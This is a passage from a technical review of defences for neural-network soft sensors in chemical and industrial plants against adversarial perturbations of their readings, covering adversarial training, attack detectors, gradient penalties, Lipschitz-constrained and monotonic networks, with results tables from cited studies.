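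The same figures also fit catastrophic overfitting, which Rice and colleagues distinguish from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, a model learns to withstand a weak attack but fails against a stronger one, even on the training records. After ordinary adversarial training, the silicon sensor's error was twice as high on unaltered readings as on attacked ones, so leaving the readings alone was already a stronger attack. If catastrophic overfitting occurred, a likely cause is the fixed set of adversarial examples, and the obvious remedy is to recompute them as the weights change.

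Suppose a network trains on a fixed set of altered records, each of which pushes its estimate up by s, and it learns to subtract a constant c from all its estimates. The mixed loss with weight α on altered records is (1 − α)c² + α(s − c)², which is smallest at c = αs. Training on altered records alone then gives no error on them and an error of s on every unaltered record, while equal weights give an error of s/2 on both. A flexible network can do better by learning to recognise altered records and correcting only those, but this stops working when an attacker uses a different pattern.

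### How close fitting harms a regression model

In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) work out how adversarial training with small attacks shapes a fitted curve. If the penalty on the size of the function is weak compared with the square of the attack size, the curve passes through the training values but is nearly flat at each training record, so it has to be steeper in between.

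Suppose two training records have temperatures of 0.40 and 0.50 of the range and butane contents of 0.30 and 0.40. A straight line through them has a slope of 1. A curve that stays flat within 0.02 of each record has to climb the same 0.10 over the remaining 0.06, at a slope of 1.67. Changing the temperature by 2% of the range has no effect on this curve's estimate at either training record, but it shifts the estimate for a new record at 0.45 by 0.033, compared with 0.020 for the straight line. This is robust overfitting in the wider sense. Zhang and Li find that adversarial training without enough regularisation can give a larger error on new data and a larger maximum slope than ordinary kernel regression, while adversarial training with suitable regularisation reduces both.

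Laboratory errors make close fitting more harmful, because a model that fits the training data exactly also reproduces the errors. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, explain why this can be harmless on clean data: the model can depart from the true relation only in narrow spikes around the training records, where new records seldom land. An attacker can shift the readings onto a spike, and will choose the worst one within reach. If 10 training records are within reach, the largest of their laboratory errors is typically about 1.8 standard deviations, and with 100 it is about 2.7. Collecting more data can therefore make an exactly fitted model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. They prove that this loss of robustness affects every method that fits the data exactly. A training error far below the laboratory's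 repeatability is therefore a warning sign in a soft sensor, even if the test error is low.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that altering an image also changes its label probabilities slightly, so keeping the original label adds label noise, which the network memorises late in training. The paper covers only classifiers, but a regression network can also memorise mismatches between altered readings and their original targets.

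Memorising needs spare capacity, though. The silicon sensor has about 6,000 weights and 10,000 training records, which leaves it less spare capacity than the image networks in which Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting. Spare capacity also isn't always harmful. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some large classifiers fit altered training data almost perfectly and still do well on new altered data, provided the data are good and the classes well separated. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

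### Domain-adaptive adversarial training

Guo, Chen and colleagues start with a soft sensor that already works well on normal records. They borrow from domain adaptation, a set of techniques for making a model trained on one kind of data work on another, and treat unaltered and altered records as the two kinds.

1. Train a substitute network on the same 10,000 records to nearly the same accuracy. It has layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, while the real sensor has layers of 64, 48, 32, 16 and 10.
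2. Attack the substitute to produce an altered version of every training record.
3. Split the real sensor in two. Its first three layers, with about 5,300 weights, become the feature extractor, which turns the eight readings into 32 features. The remaining 700 or so weights become the predictor, which turns the features into an estimate. Both parts keep their trained weights, and the predictor's weights stay frozen from here on.
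4. Attach a domain classifier to the features. This is a small network that outputs the probability that a record is altered.
5. Train the classifier to tell the domains apart. At the same time, train the extractor to lower the estimation error on both kinds of record and to raise the classifier's error.
6. Discard the classifier and join the extractor and predictor together again.

The attack in step 2 adds momentum to the knowledge-guided attack. In the original version, successive gradients had a cosine similarity between −0.5 and −0.1 for most of the search, so each step partly undid the one before. The new version blends each gradient g with the previous one, then adds it to a running total m:

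m ← 0.55m + g / (sum of absolute values in g).

Each reading then moves one step in the direction of the sign of its entry in m. A gradient from five steps earlier keeps about 5% of its original weight. The cosine similarity rose to about 1 at most steps, partly because each blended gradient contains the previous one.

The formula for the blending weight is flawed as printed. Guo, Chen and colleagues want the weight to be larger when successive gradients agree, but they define it as half the cosine similarity plus half the distance between the gradients, and the distance grows when the gradients disagree. Two gradients of length one give a weight of 0.5 whether they are identical or opposite.

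Step 5 gives the extractor and the classifier opposite objectives, and a gradient reversal layer between them lets both train at once. The layer passes features to the classifier unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that comes back, so the extractor's updates make the domains harder to separate. The extractor can then no longer lower its error by marking altered records in the features and treating them differently. Matching the two domains is also safer here than in many other uses of the technique, because every altered record has the same target as its original, so the targets have the same distribution in both domains.

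The classifier's loss settled near 1.38, or about 2 ln 2, the value for a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every record. The paper takes this as a sign that the features no longer reveal the domain, but a classifier too weak to detect the domain would give the same loss. Training a new classifier on the finished features would be a stricter check.

### Results on silicon crystal growth

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested robustness on the last 200 of the 400 test records. They compared four versions of the sensor under four attacks. The attacks were HGAA, their own momentum attack; KGAA, the knowledge-guided attack that HGAA extends; IDAO, which attacks the output directly; and one labeled RNAA. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE).

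| Test records | Undefended | Domain-adaptive, trained on HGAA | Domain-adaptive, trained on KGAA | Ordinary adversarial training on HGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 |
| HGAA | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| KGAA | 0.0041 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| IDAO | 0.0114 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 |
| RNAA | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 | 0.0040 |

Domain-adaptive training avoided the loss of clean accuracy. The version trained on HGAA examples also cut the error under HGAA and KGAA, which share an objective, by about two thirds or more, to nearly its level on unaltered records. Under IDAO the error fell by 61% but remained almost four times the undefended sensor's clean error. Under RNAA it fell only from 0.0032 to 0.0031, and the other two trained versions had larger errors than the undefended sensor. Guo, Chen and colleagues give IDAO less weight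 because its large shifts are easy to notice, but they count RNAA among the practical attacks.

The drop in clean error from 0.0012 to 0.0010 is surprising for a defence, but it could be real. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning forecasting models on attacked data also lowered their clean error on some data sets, and attributes this to reduced overfitting. However, the same procedure with KGAA examples raised the silicon sensor's clean error by 0.0002. The soft-sensor study credits the difference to HGAA's better gradient estimates, but with a few hundred test records and no repeated runs, it could also be chance.

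The table cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the domain classifier. Domain-adaptive training also weights unaltered and altered records equally, keeps the predictor frozen, and starts from a sensor that already works. Any of these could protect clean accuracy. Running the method without the classifier would isolate the classifier's effect. Another useful baseline is ordinary adversarial training, stopped when the combined error on altered and unaltered validation records is lowest. The study's 2,000 validation records are enough for this.

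A later comparison by the same group found a much smaller advantage for domain-adaptive training on the rotor-deformation sensor. With small perturbations only, domain-adaptive training gave an MAE of 0.0217 on altered records and 0.0351 on unaltered ones, against 0.0238 and 0.0361 for ordinary adversarial training. These are improvements of 9% and 3%, compared with 71% on the silicon sensor's unaltered records.

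### Detecting large perturbations and training on small ones

Guo, Li and colleagues combine two defences. A detector checks each incoming record and intercepts those with large perturbations. Records with small perturbations, which existing detectors mostly miss, go on to a soft sensor trained only on examples with small perturbations. They offer a theoretical proof that this training reduces robust overfitting.

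The linear model supports the idea for clean accuracy. With absolute weights that add up to 2.2 and an average clean error of 0.03, adversarial training adds a penalty of 0.0046 at ε = 0.02 and 0.0008 at ε = 0.005, so cutting the budget to a quarter cuts the penalty to about a sixth. Robust overfitting in the wider sense also becomes milder with smaller budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it was much weaker at a budget of 2/255 than at larger ones up to 8/255.

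The name "feature-anchored adversarial training" suggests that the scheme keeps the features of each altered record close to fixed reference features, most naturally those of the same record before alteration. That would be a stricter condition than the domain classifier imposes. The classifier compares altered and normal records only as groups, so an altered record could have the features of a different normal record without being detected, and only the estimation error would discourage this.

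The group's detector, bidirectional consistency discrimination, gave these results on large perturbations from four attacks. In the KAGAN attack, a generative network produces the altered readings without using gradients.

| Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 99.63% | 98.95% | 99.45% |
| HGAA | 98.76% | 97.55% | 98.30% |
| KGAA | 99.21% | 98.40% | 98.95% |
| KAGAN | 98.42% | 97.10% | 97.95% |

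Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of altered records that raise an alarm. The detector missed between 0.6% and 2.1% of the altered records. At one record every 15 minutes, up to two altered records a day would get past it during a sustained attack and reach a network that was never trained on large perturbations.

The three figures also imply the false alarm rate. Altered records must have made up roughly 23% to 32% of the detector's test data, and the detector must have flagged 0.3% to 1.4% of the unaltered records, which means about one false alarm a day at worst. But attacks would be far rarer in practice than in the test. If one record in a thousand were altered, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct at the KAGAN row's rates, compared with 97% in the test. An operator who sees fourteen false alarms for every real one may start to ignore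 them.

A plant also needs a substitute estimate when the detector rejects a record. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the soft sensor by sending readings that are bound to trigger an alarm. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) had already avoided this problem by combining detection with adversarial training. It sends records that the detector flags to an adversarially retrained network and all others to an ordinary one, so it always gives an estimate. A false alarm therefore lowers accuracy somewhat but doesn't interrupt the output.

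One detector of altered records was tested on data from NASA's simulated aircraft engines, which networks use to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left before it fails. The detector computes 37 features from a sliding window of readings and flags records that lie in a sparser region than their neighbours do. It averaged 89% on the F2 score, which combines precision and recall and gives recall more weight. On one data set the score was 98% when a fifth of the test records were altered, but 78% when 1% were.

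Retraining alone reduced the networks' error on altered data by 40% on average, but significantly increased their error on clean data. When the detector chose between the networks, the average root-mean-square error on mixed data was 21% to 49% lower than with the ordinary networks, depending on the data set and attack, and 15% to 37% lower than with the retrained ones. The largest reductions were 64.6% and 52%, respectively.

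Gungor and colleagues also found that a substitute trained on a different engine data set did more damage than one trained on the target's own data. In one case the error was 79.9 with the first and 46.7 with the second. Guo, Chen and colleagues chose their substitute because its accuracy was similar to the real sensor's, a criterion that may not yield the most damaging examples.

### Results on rotor deformation

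The next table shows the rotor sensor's MAE on records altered only by small perturbations and on normal records. "Ordinary" means ordinary adversarial training, and "anchored" means feature-anchored training on small perturbations.

| Attack | Altered: undefended | Altered: ordinary | Altered: anchored | Normal: undefended | Normal: ordinary | Normal: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 0.0421 | 0.0391 | 0.0282 | 0.0391 | 0.0410 | 0.0386 |
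| KGAA | 0.0415 | 0.0310 | 0.0197 | 0.0341 | 0.0361 | 0.0349 |
| HGAA | 0.0446 | 0.0267 | 0.0136 | 0.0329 | 0.0358 | 0.0338 |
| KAGAN | 0.0375 | 0.0287 | 0.0263 | 0.0326 | 0.0349 | 0.0328 |

Feature-anchored training lowered the error on altered records by 30% to 70%. On normal records it raised the error by at most 3%, and under IDAO it lowered the error by 1%.

Part of this gain comes from the smaller perturbations used in training and part from the anchoring. Guo, Li and colleagues compared three training schemes, all with small perturbations. On altered records, the error was 0.0238 for ordinary adversarial training, 0.0217 for domain-adaptive training and 0.0197 for feature-anchored training. On normal records, the errors were 0.0361, 0.0351 and 0.0349, in the same order. Feature-anchored training had 9% lower error than domain-adaptive training on altered records and less than 1% lower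 error on normal ones.

The feature-anchored figures match those in the KGAA row, so this comparison probably uses that attack. If so, restricting ordinary adversarial training to small perturbations reduced its error on altered records from 0.0310 to 0.0238 but left its error on normal records unchanged at 0.0361. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that small perturbations prevent robust overfitting, because in soft-sensor research the term concerns normal records.

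### Why the altered records have the smaller errors

The undefended rotor network has four MAEs on normal records, from 0.0326 to 0.0391, although one network tested on one set of records would have only one. Guo, Li and colleagues label the normal records by attack, which suggests a separate set for each, but their abstract, tables and captions do not explain the four values. These values differ by up to 0.0065, more than twice the largest difference between training methods within any row, so methods can be compared safely only within a row.

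Surprisingly, in all four rows, both kinds of adversarial training left the network with a smaller error on altered records than on normal ones. Under HGAA, the feature-anchored network had an error of 0.0136 on altered records and 0.0338 on normal ones. Its error on altered records was even lower than the undefended network's error on normal ones. Robustness alone cannot produce this, because a network completely insensitive to the changes would have the same error on a record before and after alteration. Either the altered and normal sets contain different records, and the altered ones are easier, or the altered readings hold information about the rotor's deformation that the true readings lack. The paper's abstract, tables and captions contain no explanation.

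Image classifiers have shown a similar problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a classifier trained on FGSM examples correctly labeled 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs but 86% to 89% of FGSM-altered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to change each pixel, so the pattern of changes reveals the label. The paper calls this label leaking and recommends against testing robustness with attacks that use the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect without using true labels to create the examples. After a network trained on one-step examples, a step in the attack's direction could lower its error instead of raising it.

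Leaking could also occur in the soft-sensor tests. HGAA and KGAA do not use the measured value, but they steer the estimate towards that of the mechanism model. The direction in which the readings move therefore depends on whether the mechanism model's estimate is higher or lower than the network's, and a network could learn to use this as extra information about the true value. After feature-anchored training, the error on altered records was lower than on normal ones by 60% for HGAA, 44% for KGAA and 27% for IDAO, which attacks the output directly. KAGAN fits the pattern less well, since it also draws on process knowledge but its error was only 20% lower.

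If leaking is the cause, the low errors are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who moves the readings in some other way gives the network no such hint. To test for leaking, one could measure the errors on the same records before alteration, after alteration, and after changes of the same size with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs should make little difference to a robust network but should raise the error of one that relies on the attack's pattern.

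## Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits

The rotor results raised the possibility that a network learns to exploit the pattern of the attack it trains on. A defence that uses no attack examples avoids that risk. The engineer can penalize sharp changes in the estimate as the readings change, or build a network whose design limits how sharply the estimate can change.

A smoothness penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the steepness of the estimate at the training records. The fitted model can still respond steeply where the data support it, and the penalty has no direct effect far from those records. A hard Lipschitz limit caps the steepness for every possible input, including readings the plant has never produced, however much data supports a steeper response.

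### A penalty on the gradient

The simplest penalty uses the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the estimate changes with each reading:

(f(x) − y)² + λ‖∇f(x)‖².

This is closely related to adversarial training. If the readings change by a small amount δ, then to first order

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

Near x the network behaves like a linear soft sensor whose weights are the components of the gradient, so the formula for the linear case applies. Let r be the clean error and G the sum of the absolute components of the gradient at x. When every reading can move by ε, the worst-case error is about |r| + εG, and its square is

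r² + 2ε|r|G + ε²G².

For small budgets, adversarial training is therefore close to ordinary training with a gradient penalty. The term ε²G² is a plain penalty with λ = ε², except that it measures the gradient by absolute values instead of squares. The term 2ε|r|G has no counterpart in a plain penalty, and it penalizes steepness more on records that the model fits badly. In the invented debutanizer model, with G = 2.2, ε = 0.02 and an average clean error of 0.03, 2ε|r|G is 0.0026 and ε²G² is 0.0019.

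Leaving that term out changes the fit. In the earlier example, a single temperature reading determines the butane content exactly and has a standard deviation of 3% of its range. Adversarial training at ε = 0.02 leaves its weight at the correct value. A plain penalty with λ = 0.0004 multiplies the weight by 0.03²/(0.03² + 0.02²), or 0.69, so the estimate changes by only 69% of any real change in butane content.

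Adding random noise to the training inputs also acts as a gradient penalty, but a much weaker one. If the noise on each input is independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the average squared error is, to first order, r² plus ε²/3 times the sum of the squared gradient components. For the debutanizer model, the extra term is 0.00012, compared with 0.0046 for adversarial training.

The first-order argument ignores curvature, and the resulting error grows with ε², so doubling the budget makes it about four times as large. A bigger weakness is that the penalty measures the slope only at the training records. The curve in Zhang and Li's analysis, which is flat at every training record and steep in between, would incur no penalty. Training with the penalty is faster than training against a 20-step attack, because each weight update needs a few gradient computations instead of about 21.

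### Smoothing without laboratory values

The term ε²G² approximates the largest squared shift of the estimate within the budget, which is the quantity in the second term of the TRADES loss. Like that term, it does not contain y, so it can also be computed on a plant's many unlabelled records. Including them narrows the gaps between records, where the estimate could go from flat to steep without being penalized.

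Feng, Zhao and Huang (2021) built a soft sensor on this principle in *Adversarial smoothing tri-regression for robust semi-supervised industrial soft sensor*. Their penalty measures the difference between the predictions for a noisy input and the clean one, and training minimises it around each record. If the noisy input is the worst one within the budget, the penalty is the same as the second term of the TRADES loss. In the earlier *Adversarial Sample Based Semi-Supervised Learning for Industrial Soft Sensor*, Feng and Zhao (2020) also generated adversarial samples to cause the maximum disturbance, but trained on them together with the original labelled records.

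The 2021 soft sensor also assigns estimated targets, called pseudo-labels, to unlabelled records. It builds on tri-training, which trains three models together and, when two agree on an unlabelled record, uses their estimate as the target for the third. This adds information only where the models' errors differ. If all three have learned the same bias from the same few laboratory samples, they will agree on a wrong value and training will reinforce it. The smoothness penalty avoids this problem because it only requires similar estimates for nearby readings.

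Feng and colleagues tested the method on one simulated and one real industrial process and report that it reduced the variance of the predictions. Their robustness tests used noise, so they provide only limited evidence of how the method would perform under attack.

For a model with several outputs, the Jacobian matrix, with one row per output and one column per input, replaces the gradient. A common penalty is the sum of its squared entries. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Method Based on Multivariable Time Series Data* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adds a Jacobian term to the training objective of an attack detector for industrial water systems. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when its copy differs too much from the original. Their attack alters the readings so that the detector misses an intrusion, and they tested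 both the attack and the defence on the BATADAL water data.

An autoencoder cannot make its Jacobian very small because it has to reproduce normal variation, which requires a slope near 1 in the directions the plant normally moves. The penalty therefore mainly suppresses responses in other directions. A soft sensor does not have to reproduce its inputs, so in principle its penalty could shrink every response to zero.

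### The Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

and L is the smallest number for which this holds. It is the steepest slope between any two points, so the worst-case error is at most the clean error plus L times the size of the largest allowed change. The definition requires a choice of how to measure that size. For the seven-input debutanizer model with every reading off by up to 0.02, three common choices give these results:

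| Size of an input change | Lipschitz constant | Largest change in the perturbation set | Bound on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.044 |
| Euclidean length | 0.96 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.084 |

The 0.96 is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and 0.053 is 0.02 × √7. The true worst shift is 0.044, so the Euclidean bound overstates it by 15%. The overstatement would be larger if one weight dominated. For a model that used only one of the seven readings, the bound would be √7, or about 2.6, times the true worst shift. Measuring a change by the sum of its absolute values gives the loosest bound here, but that bound is exact when only one reading can change, and equals 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

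Most published methods measure input changes by Euclidean length, although soft-sensor budgets usually limit each reading separately. Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, chose Euclidean length partly because the Lipschitz constant then equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere in the input space. They knew of no similar relation when a change is measured by the largest change in any single reading. But for a model with one output, the constant under that measure is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the input space.

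The constant also depends on how the engineer scales the inputs. Suppose a few start-up records double the recorded range of the debutanizer's top temperature. One unit of scaled temperature now covers twice as many degrees, so the same physical model's weight on that input rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and its Euclidean constant rises from 0.96 to 1.41. The model meets a limit of 1 before the rescaling but not after it. Limits from different data sets are therefore not comparable unless the scaling matches.

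It can also help to divide each reading by the accuracy of its instrument. A change of 1 then means the same for every input, so a single limit allows a steep response to a precise thermometer and a gentle one to a poor flowmeter. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) measures input changes by the sum of their absolute values, which makes it possible to adjust the limit for each input separately.

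### From layers to a limit on the network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard in general, but an upper bound is easy. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds an offset, and passes the results through an activation function. If the input to a layer changes by a Euclidean distance d, the product changes by at most σ(W) × d, where σ(W) is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The common activation functions have slopes of at most 1 and do not increase the distance. The next layer stretches it by at most its own norm, and so on, so for a network of m layers

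L ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_m).

Spectral normalisation keeps this product below a target. To limit the network to L, the engineer gives each of its m layers a norm of at most L^(1/m). With three layers and a limit of 3, that is 1.44 per layer. After each update of the weights, a procedure called power iteration estimates the norm, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out in *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling*:

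1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1 to get u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1 to get a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v stops changing. The length of Wv is then the estimate of σ(W).
5. Divide W by the estimate and multiply by the layer's allowance.

The length of Wv cannot exceed the true norm, so stopping early underestimates σ(W) and leaves the layer slightly steeper than intended. Wang and colleagues add 0.001 to the divisor as a margin. For a soft sensor with a few thousand weights, calculating the norms exactly after training takes almost no time and removes the uncertainty in the estimates.

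Their network is recurrent, passing a hidden state from each time step to the next, so the limit on the recurrent weights also affects how errors build up over time. If the norm of those weights is 1 and every record contains an error of size δ, the bound on the hidden state's error grows by δ at each step, to 30δ after 30 records. With a norm of 0.9, the bound never exceeds 10δ. Wang and colleagues cap the norms at just under 1, and report that the network was more robust than existing recurrent units on models of a stirred reactor and a waste-heat recovery system.

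### Why the product of norms is often too high

The product of the layer norms is a tight bound only if each layer's greatest stretch lines up with the next one's. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose the bound can be, using a network with two hidden units and a triangular output that rises from 0 to 0.5 at slope 1 and then falls back. The network's Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. Composing m copies of the network leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 2^m, so with ten copies the bound is 1,024 while the true constant is still 1.

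The two units have opposite inputs, so they are never both active, but the product doesn't account for this. Shi and colleagues define a new product that excludes such pairs, which gives exactly 1 in the example. They fit networks by least squares with a penalty on the new product. This product is a bound that covers every input, so the engineer has a proved limit after training, but can't choose it in advance because the penalty is soft. Shi and colleagues also prove that the average Lipschitz constant stays bounded as data accumulate, while the error on new data falls at the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations, the penalty lowered input sensitivity and kept accuracy comparable.

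Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can also give tighter Lipschitz bounds because it treats all layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) separates a network's linear and nonlinear parts and uses a semidefinite relaxation to impose the Lipschitz limit during training.

Keeping every layer's norm at 1 also limits which functions the network can represent. With the usual ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, it cannot even reproduce the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The standard construction adds ReLU(x) to ReLU(−x), which takes two layers of norm √2. Scaling both to norm 1 gives |x|/2, because each layer's norm counts both units although only one is active at a time.

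GroupSort avoids the waste by sorting values in pairs instead of setting any to zero, so that (0, 3, 4, 2) becomes (3, 0, 4, 2). To compute |x|, a first layer of norm 1 produces x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts the larger one first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. A second layer of norm 1 subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|.

### Constrained networks for a chemical reactor

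Tan and Wu combine GroupSort with weight matrices of spectral norm 1. They prove that such networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 to any accuracy on a bounded set of inputs, provided that the output can be multiplied by up to √2. This factor is needed because the proof joins two networks side by side to compute the larger or smaller of their outputs. Stacking their first weight matrices can raise the spectral norm to √2, so the construction scales the result down and then up again. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the factor is √2 × L, so the limit certified from the layer norms may be up to 41% above the function's actual constant. The theorem does not give the size of the network needed or show that training would find it.

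They also bound the generalisation error, the expected error on new data. The bound adds to the training error a term that falls with the square root of the number of records n. For a network with one output, the term depends on

(B/√n) × 2^(d−1) × (the smaller dimension of each weight matrix except the last, multiplied together),

where B is the greatest length of an input vector and d the number of layers. Unlike the corresponding bound for an ordinary network, it does not depend on the fitted weights. It is too large to be useful, though. Tan and Wu's smaller test network has four inputs and two hidden layers of 640 neurons, and they trained it on 10,500 records, which gives about 100B. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot vary by more than 2B over those inputs. Part of the excess comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds another matrix norm by the smaller dimension times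 the spectral norm when the square root of the dimension is enough. Correcting it lowers the value to about 2B, which still guarantees nothing.

The experiment uses a simulated stirred tank in which a heat-producing reaction turns substance A into substance B. The network receives the concentration of A, the temperature, the feed concentration and the heating rate, and predicts the concentration and temperature 3.6 seconds later. A controller uses these predictions to choose its next action. The network is not a soft sensor, since its inputs already include the concentration.

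Tan and Wu added Gaussian noise to the training data and compared the constrained networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same size, trained with the same settings. Errors are mean squared errors on the test data.

| Hidden layers | Noise (standard deviation) | Error: constrained | Error: ordinary | Lipschitz constant: constrained | Lipschitz constant: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 640 | 0.1 | 0.000036 | 0.0046 | 1.12 | 245 |
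| 2 × 1,280 | 0.1 | 0.000039 | 0.0069 | 1.12 | 268 |
| 2 × 640 | 0.2 | 0.000021 | 0.0169 | 1.11 | 251 |
| 2 × 1,280 | 0.2 | 0.000014 | 0.0310 | 1.11 | 929 |

The ordinary networks had errors about 126 to 2,220 times as large as those of the constrained networks. These errors were of the same order as the variance of the noise, as one would expect if the networks had memorised it. A controller using the smaller ordinary network produced large oscillations, while one using the constrained network behaved much like a controller with the exact equations.

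Several features of the test favour the constrained networks. The smaller network has about 415,000 weights for 10,500 records, so an ordinary fit can easily memorise noise. Guo, Chen and colleagues' silicon sensor has fewer weights than records, so its ordinary fit would probably suffer less from this. The reactor also changes little in 3.6 seconds, so the correct prediction is close to the present state and has a slope near 1, which a network with a Lipschitz limit near 1 can fit well. The constrained networks' error fell when the noise doubled, which suggests that differences between their rows are mostly chance. Tan and Wu did not attack either kind of network, but the Lipschitz constants limit the change an attack could cause in the constrained networks' output to about 1.1 times the size of the input change.

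### Results on plant-like data and the choice of a limit

*Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* compares spectral normalisation with adversarial training on four sets of tabular measurements. One set has 9,568 records from a combined-cycle power station, with four inputs for predicting electrical output. Electrical output is easy to measure, so the model is not needed as a soft sensor, but it performs the same kind of regression as one.

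| Data set | Quantity | Ordinary | Spectral normalisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Lipschitz constant | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| | MAE | 0.0070 | 0.0066 | 0.0068 |
| Car fuel use | Lipschitz constant | 2.75 | 0.76 | 1.84 |
| | MAE | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| House prices | Lipschitz constant | 18.6 | 8.1 | 16.5 |
| | MAE | 2.45 | 2.96 | 2.35 |
| Flight times | Lipschitz constant | 45.5 | 16.6 | 34.3 |
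| | MAE (seconds) | 496 | 479 | 495 |

Spectral normalisation lowered the Lipschitz constant by 56% to 72%, and adversarial training lowered it by 11% to 44%. The error rose only on house prices, by 21%. The car and house test sets have only about 80 and 100 records, so the accuracy differences on them are uncertain. The comparison also measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which spectral normalisation controls directly. Adversarial training reduces the error near the records, and it could do this well while leaving a steep region elsewhere.

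The same study fitted networks to three polynomials with known Lipschitz constants. Spectral normalisation brought the networks' constants close to the true ones, but the normalised mean absolute error rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.009. The networks used ReLU, so part of this increase may come from leaving some of the Lipschitz allowance unused, which GroupSort avoids.

The limit can come from a safety analysis. If an operator can tolerate a shift of 0.03 in the butane estimate and all seven readings may be off by 0.02, the Euclidean norm of the input error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.03/0.053, or 0.57. The invented linear model has a constant of 0.96 and would have to become much less sensitive to its inputs to meet this limit.

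The alternative is to tune the limit on data, but the best value depends on which data are used. *Neural-ESO* (2026) gives an example from learning-based control, where a network helps a controller follow a path. Under normal conditions, the average tracking error was 2.73 cm with a limit of 0.2, 0.71 cm with 0.5, 0.37 cm with 1.0 and 1.43 cm with 2.0. Under conditions unlike the training data, a limit of 0.5 was best, with an error of 0.63 cm compared with 1.53 cm for a limit of 1.0. An engineer who tunes the limit only on clean plant data will tend to choose one that is too high for disturbed conditions.

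*Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (2025) takes a softer approach in a model of liquid mixtures. The model scales each layer's weights to norm 1 and multiplies them by a trainable constant for that layer, and the loss includes a penalty on the product of these constants. Fitting the data then determines how the steepness is divided between the layers, whereas equal allowances of L^(1/m) fix the division in advance.

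### Networks that respect the sign of an effect

Engineers often know the direction of an effect even when they do not know its size. A monotonic network guarantees that its estimate never falls when a chosen input rises and the other inputs stay the same. Kitouni and colleagues start with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and add a straight line:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the monotonic inputs).

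The slope in each of those inputs is then between 0 and 2λ, so it cannot be negative. If an effect is known to be negative, the same method works with the sign of the input reversed. The added line also doubles the steepest possible response to these inputs, so a limit of 1 on them requires λ = 0.5.

The sign constraint removes the large opposing weights that correlated readings can produce, such as the 3 and −2 on the debutanizer's two bottom thermometers. If the estimate may not fall when either reading rises, neither weight can be negative. The weights must still add up to 1, so errors of ε in both readings shift the estimate by at most ε instead of 5ε. When the sign of every effect is known, the highest and lowest estimates occur at two opposite corners of the perturbation set, so two evaluations of the network give the exact worst case.

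Kitouni and colleagues developed the method for particle physics, where it selects collision events at the Large Hadron Collider. They also fitted it to noisy samples of a logarithm with some regions missing. Ordinary networks fitted the noise and behaved unpredictably in the gaps, while the monotonic ones kept rising. Training data for soft sensors has similar gaps, because a plant seldom runs outside its usual operating window. *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge* (2020) notes that varying process settings beyond well-tested windows is usually costly, so knowing the direction of an effect can help compensate for the missing data. Several of the methods it reviews enforce the direction only at chosen sampling points, so the model can still violate it between them.

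*Monotonic Neural Network* (2021), on the energy use of chiller plants, describes both a penalty for slopes with the wrong sign and a network that is monotonic by construction. The network uses only non-negative weights, which limits what it can fit, so it also has a direct connection from the inputs to the hidden layer and a more flexible activation function. Adding a linear term avoids the need for non-negative weights.

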